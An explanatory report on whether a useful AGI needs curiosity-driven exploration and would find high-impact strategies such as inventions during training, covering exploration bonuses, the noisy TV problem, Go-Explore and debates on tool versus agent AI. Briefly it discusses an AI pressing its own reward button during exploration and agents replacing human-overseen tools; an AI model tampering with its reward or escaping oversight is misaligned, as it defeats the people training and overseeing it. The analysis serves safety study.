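# Whether a useful AGI must explore out of curiosity, and whether it would then discover strategies such as inventing new technology

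## The claim and the ideas it rests on

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. One claim is that a useful AGI would have to try things nobody has shown it, and do so out of curiosity. According to this claim, it would then tend to discover strategies with very large effects, such as inventing new technology, probably while its developers were still training it. Most of the ideas behind the claim come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn by trial and error.

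Suppose a company tells an agent (a program that chooses actions and carries them out) to cut a factory's energy use. The agent could adjust the settings it already controls, such as by lowering the oven temperature a little or running the compressors at night. It could copy a method that other factories use, such as piping waste heat from the ovens into the building's heating. Or it could invent a production process that needs no ovens. Any of these might satisfy the company, but the claim is only about the last. A new process would have effects far beyond the factory. Competitors would adopt it, oven makers would lose business, and people might find uses for it that the company had not considered. A *high-impact strategy* reaches its goal in a way that changes a great deal outside the task, for good or ill.

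A new strategy isn't necessarily high-impact. An agent that tunes three hundred settings at once may well find a combination no engineer has ever run, and the only effect may be a lower electricity bill.

### Learning from reward

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) quotes the standard textbook definition of reinforcement learning, which is learning "how to map situations to actions so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". The map from situations to actions is called the *policy*, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. For the factory, the network would take in the temperatures, the day's orders and the price of electricity, and output a probability for each action the agent could take.

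The *reward* is a number that the training set-up computes from what happened, say the kilowatt-hours saved minus a penalty for spoiled goods. An *episode* is one attempt at the task from start to end, perhaps one simulated week. If the agent receives rewards r₁, r₂, and so on up to r_T over the T steps of an episode, its total for that episode is

G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Many algorithms give later rewards less weight. Training runs many episodes and adjusts the network after each batch, so that actions that led to a high total reward become more likely in similar situations. This adjustment is called *reinforcement*. Turner thinks the word "maximize" in the textbook definition misleads people because, in his view, reward strengthens whatever behaviour came before it and need not become one of the agent's goals.

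On either account, the algorithm receives a score for what the agent did, not the right answer. If no episode contains the oven-free process, the agent is never rewarded for it, so training cannot reinforce it directly. The agent might still come up with the process later by generalising from other things it has learned.

The *horizon* is the number of steps between the start of a task and its result. A change to a thermostat shows up on the meter within the hour, but a new production process might take months of tests, most of which use energy and save none, before the meter shows an improvement. Long horizons often come with scarce rewards. In an article by Quanta Magazine (2017), the computer scientist Rein Houthooft explained that an agent can't tell whether it is doing anything right if its environment doesn't supply rewards quickly and regularly enough. His fellow researcher Pulkit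 Agrawal said that "in the real world, there are no points". Somebody has to write the reward, and a reward that works in one place may be useless in another. The article's example was AlphaGo, which beat the world's top human Go player. AlphaGo's carefully defined reward would need extensive changes to serve any other purpose.

A year later, The Economist's *Head full of brains, shoes full of feet* (2018) described OpenAI's agents losing badly to human players at Dota 2, a strategy game with long stretches in which the score doesn't change. The article suggested that a more curious way of learning might have helped. This was a conjecture about one game, but it shows why people connected curiosity with long horizons. During those stretches, something other than the score has to guide what the agent tries.

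The same difficulty appears with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *The Era of Exploration*, an essay on how such models learn, contrasts coding puzzles and formal proofs, where a program can check the answer, with writing a research report, where feedback is sparse or ambiguous. It argues that the harder problem is transferring skill from the checkable tasks to the others. The factory falls somewhere between the two, because a meter can verify the energy saving but can't measure whether a half-finished invention is promising.

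### Using what is known or trying something else

At every step an agent can take the action that currently looks best, or it can take one whose result is uncertain. Taking the uncertain action is *exploration*. (The usual name for the alternative is "exploitation", which here just means using what one knows.)

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the value of trying something new depends on the time left. The agent has a schedule that saves 5 per cent of the factory's energy every day. It could try another schedule, which has a one in ten chance of saving 20 per cent and otherwise saves nothing. If only one day remains, the agent should keep its current schedule, because the other's expected saving is only 2 per cent. If a hundred days remain, a one-day trial loses an expected 3 percentage points on that day, but there is a one in ten chance that the new schedule proves better and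 the agent gains 15 points a day for the other 99 days. That makes an expected gain of 0.1 × 15 × 99 = 148.5 points, far more than the expected loss. The trial would break even with only two days left after it.

The calculation relies on one day being enough to reveal whether the schedule works, and on a failed trial doing no lasting harm. If a bad schedule could crack an oven, the agent would have to subtract the cost of the oven. If the trial took ninety days, little time would remain to benefit from the result. Inventing a process is much more like the ninety-day trial, so even though some exploration is obviously worthwhile, that doesn't show that exploring in search of inventions is.

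Some theorems guarantee that, under certain conditions, a learning algorithm will end up with the best possible policy. Turner describes one such algorithm, value iteration, which keeps a table with an estimated value for each state of the world and repeatedly passes value back from each state to the states that lead to it. If a distant state carries a huge reward, its value spreads backwards until the estimates can guide the agent there from wherever it is. Such an algorithm could not overlook the oven-free process, provided the process was in the table. But Turner points out that the conditions fail in the real world. An AI that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself, so real agents won't explore that way.

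What a real agent discovers therefore depends on its *exploration policy*, the rule that decides what it tries, when and how often. The rule can be crude, such as taking a random action one time in twenty, or it can direct the agent towards whatever it would learn most from. *You can't skip exploration*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, uses "exploration" only for the directed kind. It defines exploration as using a model of the world, and a taste for which novelties are promising, to choose the activities that will give the most informative observations, which then improve both the model and the taste. The essay contrasts this with occasionally stumbling on something informative, although it also counts deliberately setting up the conditions for lucky finds as exploration. This report uses the broader meaning, which includes random trials, because it leaves open whether exploration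 must be directed, and calls the narrower kind "directed exploration".

The essay also argues that some societies advance in science and technology while others stand still because of how much and how well they explore. This is a reasonable reading of history, but it is weaker evidence about a single AI system, which starts with access to much of what those societies wrote down. Having those results may reduce the system's need to run new experiments, or it may let the system run much better ones.

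When a model learns from its own attempts, exploration also determines its training data. *The Era of Exploration* explains that exploration directly controls how diverse those data are, and that diverse data enable a model to handle requests it has not met before. A worked example in a textbook shows the learner the whole answer, but an attempt at a task shows only its own result, so an agent that repeats the same attempt keeps learning the same thing.

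### Three things people call curiosity

In everyday speech, "curious" can describe what someone does, what motivates them to do it, or what they care about. Arguments about AI go wrong when they switch between these meanings partway through.

*Curious behaviour* is seeking out and investigating what one doesn't yet understand, whatever the motive. A factory agent that shuts down one compressor for ten minutes to see which machines lose pressure is showing curious behaviour, even if its only aim is to save energy.

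A *curiosity drive* is a reward or motive attached to novelty or to learning itself, apart from any use it has. A developer could give the agent a bonus each time its predictions turn out wrong, and the agent might then test the lights in an empty storeroom because it hadn't learned how they work. *Emergent exploration*, a post on a personal blog, notes that much research goes into designing such bonuses. It contrasts this approach with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner, which has no separate mechanism for exploring and picks the policy with the highest expected return given its beliefs. AIXI shows that an agent can be defined without a drive to explore, but no computer can run it, so it is weak evidence about what is practical.

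Finally, someone can *value curiosity for its own sake*. Suppose a mathematician is offered a machine that will answer every question she might usefully ask, on the condition that she loses all interest in the answers. If she refuses, she values curiosity as part of a good life, not only for what it gets her. Valuing curiosity is more than having the drive, because a person can have a drive and wish to be rid of it, as people do with the craving for cigarettes.

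We can tell these apart by what an agent does once further knowledge stops being useful. An agent that investigates only for its task will stop, while one with a drive will carry on as long as things surprise it. An agent that values curiosity will also resist attempts to make it less curious, at least if nothing else it cares about weighs against this.

The distinction matters because evidence for one sense is easy to mistake for evidence for another. Nate Soares, an AI-safety researcher, argues for the view in the title of his essay *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. A commenter replied that an agent will learn curiosity, like any other capability, if it helps earn reward, but won't learn to explore if the task can be done without exploration. On that view, how much curious behaviour training produces depends on the tasks.

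### The claim in four steps

With these terms in place, the claim comes apart into four steps:

1. Useful work, of the kind that would make an AGI worth building, needs strategies that nobody has demonstrated.
2. Finding such strategies needs directed exploration.
3. Directed exploration needs curiosity.
4. A curious agent will more likely than not find high-impact strategies during training.

Each step can be false even if the others are true. An AGI that did only familiar work, but did it cheaply and around the clock, might be well worth building. New strategies might come from recombining what people have already written, or from blind search on a very large scale. An agent might investigate things purely because the results help with its task. Directed exploration would then require curious behaviour, which is true almost by definition, but not a drive to be curious. And a curious agent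 might spend its whole training finding small improvements, or might have its first big idea only after the developers have deployed it.

The last possibility depends on what counts as a *discovery in training*. Here it means that the agent carries out the strategy in a training episode, so that any reward it earns can reinforce the strategy and make it more likely in later episodes. Acquiring knowledge from which the agent could later work out the strategy does not count.

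The steps also differ in strength. The first three are about what an agent *must* do, so one good counterexample is enough to refute any of them. The fourth is about what an agent *tends* to do, so it needs evidence about how often such discoveries happen, and a single success or counterexample matters little. A weaker version of the fourth step is that a curious agent *could* find a high-impact strategy in training, which one clear case would establish. People can easily defend this weaker claim and then argue as though they had shown the stronger one.

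Even someone who gives each step an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the steps before it are true, should give all four together only about a 41 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). But the conclusion could still be true if an earlier step were false. For example, if useful work turned out not to require invention, developers might still build agents that explore widely, and those agents might still invent things.

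People argue about this because a search capable of finding an invention may also find strategies its designers don't want. *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) discusses this worry using a much simpler example. Turner imagines a person who trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. He considers the objection that the AI might press the button itself while exploring early in training, and so become more likely to press it again. His answer is to keep the button away from the AI until it can model what pressing it would do. Designers can do this because they know where the button is, but they would have to block an invention before anyone had thought of it.

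## Which useful work needs strategies nobody has demonstrated

The first step of the claim is that an AGI worth building must use strategies nobody has demonstrated. We can test this by sorting work into three grades, based on how much of the method people already know.

Vaccine makers do all three grades of work. A plant that fills another batch of this year's flu vaccine is *repeating* a known method. When the flu virus changes, scientists *adapt* the method, keeping most of the process and working out the details for the new strain. Making the first vaccine for a disease is an *open problem*, because nobody knows which method will work or whether any will.

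The borders between these grades are blurred. Every updated flu vaccine and every email contains something new. If a new detail counted as a new strategy, nearly all work would need strategies nobody has demonstrated, and the first step would be true but uninteresting. So a strategy should count as new only if the general method is new. Even then, people often can't grade a problem until they have solved it, because it may need only an old method that nobody had thought to try.

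*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training* (Barnett and Gillen, 2024) describes a similar scale, from copying training data, through finding Go strategies that nobody has seen, to inventing special relativity from scratch. Finding a new Go strategy is much easier than solving most open problems, because a program can play millions of games and learn immediately who won each one, whereas a single vaccine trial may take years.

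### Why a fixed stock of methods runs out

Peter Barnett and Jeremy Gillen wrote their report at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-safety organisation, but speak only for themselves. They consider AIs that could do science on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer. Nobody can give an AI the steps for such a project, so people can only describe the result they want, such as a treatment that removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed. Barnett and Gillen compare this to asking someone to bake a cake and letting them work out the recipe.

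A project like this runs into obstacles that nobody can list beforehand. The researchers might lack a skill, run short of a resource, or disagree about which data to trust. Barnett and Gillen argue that there could be arbitrarily many such obstacles, so an AI can't have memorised a strategy for each one and has to work out strategies as it goes.

Part of their argument is about computation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a project might meet any of a million obstacles but actually meets fifty. Preparing a strategy for every possible obstacle would take 20,000 times as much computation as working out the fifty when they came up. This is persuasive for a single project, but less so for a system that many people use. If a million projects each met fifty obstacles from the same list, preparing a million strategies in advance would take less computation than working out fifty million as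 they came up. The other part of their argument is that nobody can prepare for a kind of obstacle that nobody foresaw, however much computation they have.

Even if an AI meets unforeseen obstacles, it may not have to invent anything. A plumber doesn't know what she will find behind a wall, but she can nearly always deal with it by adapting methods that other plumbers use. The first step of the claim follows only if some obstacles can't be overcome by adapting known methods.

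Barnett and Gillen's historical examples support this for very large projects. During the Manhattan Project, scientists invented Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a quantity that is too hard to calculate exactly by averaging over many random samples. No AI trained before the project could have learned these methods from examples. The physiologists Hodgkin and Huxley also needed a new kind of experiment to discover how nerve cells produce their electrical signals. Most nerve fibres are too thin for an electrode, but the experiment became possible because someone had noticed that some squid have extremely large nerve fibres.

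Not every open problem needs a new strategy. If an AI cured a cancer by testing every pair of existing drugs on it, it would have found a new treatment by an old method. Barnett and Gillen also use the word "novel" more broadly than the claim needs, for any task that requires the AI to do things it wasn't initially trained to do. One of their examples of a new skill is writing French, for an AI that has never seen any. Millions of people can demonstrate French, so the example shows only that the AI must be able to learn, not that it must invent anything.

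Some researchers include invention in their definition of AGI. They picture an agent, or a team of agents, that makes new plans when the old ones fail, founds and runs companies, and invents science and technology on its own, as human societies do. If AGI means this, the first step is true by definition. But most people in those societies never invent a technology, and an AI system could do most intellectual work as well as skilled people do without inventing technology either.

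### What people use AI for now

Barnett and Gillen accept that some valuable work, such as writing relatively simple code, doesn't have the features they describe. They think an AI could easily be both good at such tasks and safe, but that it couldn't speed up research dramatically because it would lack skills such as designing novel experiments and working out theories from data.

Current usage figures are consistent with a large demand for repeating and adapting demonstrated strategies. The technology news site The Decoder reported on a million conversations that Anthropic sampled in February 2026 from people and programs using its AI model, Claude. Coding was the most common use on Anthropic's chat service, Claude.ai, at 35 per cent. Scientific tasks have a much smaller share, which rose from 6 per cent of Claude use to just over 7 per cent during the first eight months of 2025, according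 to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*.

These figures cover only one company's users, and Anthropic sorted the conversations by task, not by novelty. Copying a standard login page and looking for an algorithm that nobody has found would both count as coding. A scientist might only want help formatting a table. The share of use that goes to open problems could therefore be well above or below 7 per cent. People may also ask for few inventions because they don't expect the systems to produce any.

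Still, few programmers need a new algorithm on a given day, so most of these requests probably involve known methods.

### Dividing research among many services

Even open problems may not require a single AI that searches for strategies. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that developers instead build many AI services, each with a bounded task. Some would translate or drive cars, and others would develop new services as people needed them. He called the result "comprehensive AI services". In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), the slides for a talk, he described research and development as "a bunch of tasks to automate".

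Drexler applies this to curing cancer, an example Barnett and Gillen later used. He divides biomedical research into jobs such as developing techniques, running experiments, modelling biological systems and deciding which projects get money. Different AI systems would do different jobs, and physicians, regulators and others would oversee them. He finds it hard to imagine developers treating all of this as one task for one system to learn.

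His sketch of an engineering service shows where new ideas would come from. The service asks a person what they want to build and turns the answers into a technical specification. It then generates candidate designs, simulates each one and scores it against the specification. To cut the factory's energy use, the service might propose ten thousand production processes and simulate them all without experimenting on the real ovens.

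This is still a search for something nobody has demonstrated. Dividing the work changes which component searches and how much it can affect. Drexler himself writes that search guided by curiosity and imagination can find unexpected solutions. He thinks developers can apply skills learned this way to bounded tasks, although he sees particular risks in systems that act flexibly in the physical world or among people.

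The proposal is weakest where a discovery changes what the project should do next. Once someone has learned about the squid's nerve fibres, somebody has to plan new experiments and divide up the work again. Drexler expects people to keep making the big strategic decisions, choosing among options that AI systems suggest. Barnett and Gillen object to a similar arrangement, in which people decide what an AI should learn next, because those people would have to understand both the problem and the gaps in the AI's abilities, and research would go little faster than it does now. Drexler also allows for a service that coordinates the other services, but if that service chose the strategy for the whole project, it would look much like the single agent he wanted to avoid.

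Large language models have weakened one of his reasons for expecting narrow systems. He thought that making a system efficient at one task would remove its other abilities, so an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path. A single language model can now translate, write software and plan a journey. The proposal is still feasible because developers can give copies of the model separate, narrow jobs, but they have less reason to build a different system for each job.

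### Why tools might give way to agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that AIs that only give advice will lose out to AIs that act. Gwern argues mainly against Holden Karnofsky's earlier proposal for "tool AIs", which work out the best action and show it to a person instead of carrying it out, as Google Maps shows a driver the best route. The argument also applies to Drexler's services where they leave the choice to people.

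Half of the argument is economic. If a human overseer accounts for half the time that a trading program takes over each decision, then no improvement to the program can more than double its speed. In general, if AI takes over a fraction p of the work, measured by the time it used to take, and does that part s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

However large s becomes, the overall speedup stays below 1 / (1 − p). Barnett and Gillen have in mind AIs that speed up research about thirty times, so p must be about 97 per cent. A ten-year project would then take four months, and every decision people kept for themselves would have to fit into that time.

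The other half is about learning, which can take far fewer examples when the agent chooses them. Suppose a glaze cracks above some temperature within a range of 100 degrees, and a potter wants to find that temperature to within a degree. An agent could test the middle of the range, then the middle of whichever half remained, and finish after seven tests. If somebody else picked the temperatures at random, it would need on the order of a hundred. Gwern cites a similar result for a toy problem, in which choosing the examples cuts the number needed to reach an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

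Choosing actions matters even more when success is rare. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip anything, so a recording of its movements would contain almost no examples of gripping to learn from. An agent can instead try its best guess, learn from the result and try a better one. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, but became superhuman by playing against itself and reaching positions those games didn't contain.

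Gwern also gives a proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, because it can choose to only give advice. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and enough time for the gains from exploration to outweigh the losses. An agent in the factory might crack several ovens before it learned to leave them alone.

These are good reasons to expect that systems which choose their own actions and data will often do better. But a system can be worse than its rival and still be useful, so these reasons don't show that useful work needs new strategies. They also don't show that one agent should do the whole job. AlphaGo explored a great deal but could only play Go, so it fits Drexler's picture of a bounded service as well as it fits Gwern's picture of an agent.

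### How much usefulness the first step assumes

The formula above also shows how much an AI could speed up science without inventing anything. Suppose that 80 per cent of the time on a research project is spent repeating and adapting known methods, such as preparing samples and writing code to analyse the results. If AI did all of this instantly and left the open problems to people, the project would go five times as fast. To make it go thirty times as fast, the AI would also have to do five-sixths of the remaining work instantly. The 80 per cent figure is made up, and the real share must vary a lot between fields, but a fivefold speed-up would be extremely useful in any of them.

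So if "useful" means worth more than it costs, the first step is false, because an AGI could pay for itself by repeating and adapting known methods. If "useful" means able to carry out very large scientific projects with little human help, the first step is probably true, since the history of such projects suggests that no known method can overcome some obstacles. Barnett and Gillen assume that people will try to use powerful AIs for such projects. That seems likely, given what a cure for cancer would be worth, but people could want an AGI that does this and still pay for one that does less.

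## How learning agents explore: random trials and rewards for novelty

The second step of the claim is that finding new strategies needs directed exploration. A combination lock with four buttons and a code of twenty presses shows how much direction can matter. Any wrong press sends the agent back to the start, and the agent gets a reward only when the lock opens.

An agent that presses buttons at random has a one in four chance of being right at each step, so it succeeds about once in 4²⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) attempts. At a thousand attempts a second, that would take about 35 years. Another agent could remember the presses that worked, replay them and then try a button it hasn't yet tested at the next step. It would need at most four tests at each of the twenty steps, or 80 in total, and would open the lock within 650 presses, including those it repeats after mistakes.

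The example assumes that the lock always responds the same way, that the agent can recognise progress, and that mistakes only waste time. If the lock gave no feedback until the twentieth press, the agent could only rule out one full code at a time and would still need about 550 billion attempts on average. If the lock turned one press in ten into a wrong one, the agent would get through nineteen known steps only about once in seven attempts. In the factory, an agent couldn't easily recognise progress towards an oven-free process.

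In principle, an agent could work out the best way to explore before it started. Lopes and Montesano (2014), in *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, write this as a choice among all possible exploration policies π. In simplified form, the agent wants

π* = the policy π that maximises f(C(π), L(π))

where C(π) is the cost of carrying out the policy, L(π) is the error left in what the agent has learned, and f weighs one against the other. They call this problem intractable in general. The agent would have to foresee everything each policy might teach it and how it would then change its plans. Researchers therefore use simpler rules, and each rule fails somewhere.

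### Occasional random actions

The simplest rule is to take the action that looks best most of the time and a random action now and then. If Q(a) is the agent's estimate of the reward that will follow action a, the agent

- takes the action with the highest Q(a) with probability 1 − ε
- takes any action at random with probability ε

Researchers call this *ε-greedy*. It works if the estimates soon become informative. With the lock, the estimates stay at zero until it opens, so the agent has no reason to prefer any action and does no better than one that presses at random.

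The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* became the standard test for this problem. The player moves through a pyramid of 24 rooms, collecting keys and avoiding hazards. Even a perfect player can go hundreds of steps between rewards. DQN, an early algorithm for learning to play games from screen images, scored nothing after 200 million frames of ε-greedy play, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

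Raising ε doesn't solve this, because the random actions that help an agent explore a new place also make it less likely to get there. Suppose an agent has somehow learned the first nineteen presses of the lock. With ε at 0.05, it gets through them about half the time and can then test the last button. With ε at 0.5, it gets through them about once in 7,500 attempts.

### Bonuses for rarely visited states

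A bonus can reward progress long before the task does. The agent then learns from the sum

r = r_task + β × r_bonus

where β sets how much the bonus matters. *Count-based* methods keep a tally n(s) of the agent's visits to each state s and pay less as the tally grows. A common choice makes the bonus term

β / √n(s)

With β = 1, the agent earns a bonus of 1 for its first visit to a state, 0.5 for its fourth and 0.1 for its hundredth. On the lock, it would earn a bonus for reaching step seven even though the lock was still shut. Reinforcement would then make the first six presses more likely, giving the agent more chances to find the seventh.

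The bonus can also pull an agent away from a small reward. The agent in *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* found a reward at a dead end in Montezuma's Revenge and got stuck there for a few episodes, until novelty rewards drew it in the opposite direction.

Counting breaks down when states rarely repeat. A camera almost never takes exactly the same picture twice, so nearly every state would have a count of one. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) replaces the tally with a *pseudo-count*. A model estimates how probable the current screen is, trains on that screen once and then estimates again. If the probability rises from ρ to ρ′, the pseudo-count is

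N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

A pseudo-count is calculated from how much a model's probability for a screen rises after the agent sees that screen once more. It is the number of earlier visits that would produce the same rise if the model were a table of frequencies. A rise from 1 per cent to 2 per cent implies about one earlier visit, and a rise from 1 per cent to 1.01 per cent implies about 99. A screen the agent has never seen can therefore have a high pseudo-count, and earn only a small bonus, if it resembles familiar ones. The method is designed to work this way, but if a small key in the corner of a familiar room barely changes the model's probability, the agent gets almost no bonus for finding it.

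### Rewards for surprise

An agent can also earn a bonus when its predictions fail. It learns a model f that predicts what it will see next from its current observation x_t and its action a_t. The bonus is the model's squared error:

r_bonus = ‖f(x_t, a_t) − φ(x_{t+1})‖²

Here φ turns a screen into a shorter list of numbers. As the agent gains experience of a place, its predictions improve and it stops receiving a novelty reward there.

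In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents on this bonus alone in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. They used the game scores only to judge the results and never gave them to the agents. They also hid the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal the aim. In Breakout, for example, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, an agent can score highly just by trying to stay alive.

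Most agents learned to score anyway. In Breakout, each brick that disappears leaves a more complicated pattern, and losing the game brings back the familiar wall, so an agent looking for surprises keeps the ball in play. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on 2,048 simultaneous copies of the game discovered 11 levels. When curious agents controlled both sides of a game of Pong, the rallies eventually became so long that they broke the software running the game.

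The results depended on what the agents had to predict. Predicting raw pixels worked badly in every environment tested, probably because irrelevant details dominated the errors. Predicting learned features worked better. These came from a network trained to predict which action came between two screens, so that the features would capture what the agent could control. With them, the curious agent outscored a random one in 75 per cent of the Atari games. With features from a network whose random weights never changed, it did so in 70 per cent.

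Outscoring a random player is a weak test, and in a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agent scored lower than the random player. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity worked so often because game designers place new things along the path they want players to follow. Nobody has arranged chemistry so that the most surprising experiments lead to a better factory. The game scores are therefore weak evidence that seeking surprise would lead an agent to useful inventions.

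The same researchers also combined the bonus with a task reward in a maze of nine rooms, where the agent got a point only for reaching the goal. Agents with the bonus typically learned to reach the goal every time, while agents without it never found the goal.

### The noisy TV problem

Some things stay unpredictable however long an agent studies them. Suppose the agent finds a television and a button that switches it to one of 16 channels at random. The best possible model gives each channel a probability of 1/16. If the bonus is the agent's *surprisal*, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to what happened, every press gives a bonus of −log₂(1/16) = 4 bits. A new corridor might give 10 bits at first, but less each time the agent walks down it. Once the corridor gives less than 4 bits, the agent gets a larger bonus by staying at the television and pressing the button forever.

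Burda and colleagues put such a television into their maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel. The television slowed learning drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after enough training.

The same problem can occur in a game without a television. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent rewarded for prediction errors that ended up moving back and forth between two rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. The game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, a standard precaution to stop agents from memorising a fixed list of moves. Near the boundary, the agent therefore could not reliably predict which room it would be in next, so it kept collecting its bonus there.

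### Random network distillation

That paper's own method, *random network distillation*, asks the agent to predict something that isn't random. It uses a network f whose weights the researchers set at random and never change. For each screen x, f outputs a list of numbers. A second network, f̂, learns to guess those numbers from the screens the agent has visited. The bonus is its error:

r_bonus = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

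The numbers are meaningless, but the same screen always produces the same ones, so f̂ can learn them. Its error is small for screens like those it has trained on and larger for unfamiliar ones. Once the agent has seen both sides of a coin, tossing it no longer brings a reward, because f̂ doesn't have to predict which side will come up. A screen full of static still causes trouble because each pattern is new.

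The method scored an average of 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge, against 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus. It often found 22 of the 24 rooms, while an earlier agent using pseudo-counts had found 15. One agent found 21 rooms even without access to the score. But on Pitfall!, where rewards are even rarer, the algorithm earned no points with or without the bonus.

Burda and colleagues also report that their agent only rarely stumbled on a plan that required saving keys. The level has four keys and six doors, and any key opens any door but works only once. To get through the two doors before the last room, the agent has to save two keys by leaving two easier doors shut, even though opening them would earn an immediate reward. The bonus made the agent try nearby things, such as picking up an object, but wasn't enough to make it save keys for much later. Inventing a technology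 usually requires giving up many such immediate rewards, with less certainty about the eventual result.

### Learning progress and information gain

Instead of paying for errors, a bonus can pay for getting rid of them. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed versions of both ideas in 1991. He is also one of the authors of Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, who describe the change as a move from "what surprises the agent" to "what the agent is coming to understand". In a formula close to the one that Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, uses, the *learning progress* on some experience D is

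r_bonus = L(θ_old; D) − L(θ_new; D)

where L is the model's prediction error, and θ_old and θ_new are its settings before and after an update.

This avoids the noisy TV for a simple reason. The average squared error on any observation has a part B, which comes from what the model hasn't learned, and a part σ², which comes from randomness and which no model can remove. An agent paid for its error receives B + σ², so it keeps receiving σ² when there is nothing left to learn. An agent paid for progress receives

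(B_old + σ²) − (B_new + σ²) = B_old − B_new

and the noise cancels out. The numbers below are invented, and both rewards use the same errors.

| Visit | Error in a new room | Progress in the room | Error at the TV | Progress at the TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | – | 10 | – |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

The agent rewarded for prediction errors prefers the television from the start, while the one rewarded for learning progress studies the room until it has little left to learn there and then leaves.

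In practice the cancellation is only approximate. An agent sees individual errors, which rise and fall by chance, and a large network can memorise particular frames of static, which looks like progress. A worse problem for invention is that some subjects show no progress until the learner has studied them for a long time. An encrypted page looks like noise until someone breaks the cipher, so an agent rewarded for recent progress would leave it for something easier.

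In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) deal with the luck by training a second network to predict how large the first network's error was before its latest update. The bonus is this predicted earlier error minus the current error, both on a logarithmic scale. They tested it on a simulated car in a valley, and added a control that let the agent replace its observations with random numbers. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and counted how many each method visited.

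| Method | Regions visited without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 77% | 67% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91% | 61% |
| Random network distillation | 46% | 28% |
| Prediction error on learned features | 91% | 13% |

The collapse in the last row is another case of the noisy TV problem. The difference between 67 and 61 per cent is less convincing, because each figure averages only five runs, which varied a lot. Without the noise, four of the six rival methods visited more regions than learning progress did, so it seems to protect against noise more than it improves exploration in general. On Montezuma's Revenge, however, Hou and colleagues report that learning progress reached a meaningful score within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed 50 million.

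*Information gain* measures learning more directly, through the agent's beliefs. If p(θ) is the probability it gave to each possible explanation θ before it saw the data D, and p(θ | D) is the probability afterwards, the gain in bits is

IG = Σ p(θ | D) × log₂( p(θ | D) / p(θ) )

Suppose an agent has four equally likely explanations for why a new material is brittle. An experiment that rules out two of them doubles the probability of each of the others, from 1/4 to 1/2, so the agent gains 1 bit of information. An experiment with random readings that are equally likely under all four explanations gives it no information. Amayuelas and colleagues contrast an agent that tests its ideas about a material in an arbitrary order with one that runs the experiment it expects to learn the most from. But for a large network, the explanations are all the possible settings of its weights, and Hou and colleagues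 note that methods for tracking beliefs about these settings require a lot of computation and are hard to use with images.

### When the most informative action doesn't pay

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) compares these rewards on a machine simple enough to analyse exactly. The machine has an alarm that may ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice. It can either inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display off, or keep the display on and play with it. The display responds to the buttons with digits and random colours, by a rule the agent already knows. The agent can observe the alarm in either case.

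Inspecting teaches the agent more than playing, because once it knows the rule it could simulate everything the display would have shown. If it plays instead, it can wait through any amount of silence and still not know whether the alarm will ring later. But an agent that maximises surprisal always plays, because each random colour gives it 1 bit. An agent with the count bonus also plays if it has at least 64 steps, because the active display keeps producing varied readings. So does an agent rewarded for *empowerment*, which is how much its actions can influence what it observes.

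Information gain works better as a reward under certain conditions. Viteri and colleagues prove that total information gain, with later gains counting as much as earlier ones, always favours a strictly more informative policy if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a nonzero probability. Other versions of the reward can still favour a less informative policy. The proofs describe the best policy under each reward, and an agent still in training might learn more before reaching it. But they show that these failures aren't merely due to weak learning algorithms, because an agent that maximised its novelty reward perfectly could still ignore the most informative option.

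### Remembering where to return

*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga et al., 2020) attributes the failures of novelty bonuses to two other problems. In *detachment*, an agent collects the bonuses near a doorway, wanders off and forgets how to get back. In *derailment*, it knows how to get back but takes so many random actions on the way that it never arrives.

Their method, Go-Explore, is similar to the agent with the good memory at the combination lock. It keeps an archive of the places it has reached and the best route to each one. It picks a place, returns there, takes 100 random actions and adds any new places to the archive. To decide whether a place is new, it shrinks the screen to a coarse grey picture and compares it with those in the archive. In the main experiments it returned by loading a saved game, which takes no steps. The researchers then trained a network on the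 best routes, with some of its actions repeated at random, so that it would learn to play the game rather than replay a list of actions.

The original *Go-Explore* (2019) averaged 43,763 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with around 11,500 for the best earlier methods based on intrinsic rewards. It averaged 666,474 when the researchers also supplied game-specific information, such as the room number and the keys the player is carrying. A year later the method exceeded the human record of 1.2 million.

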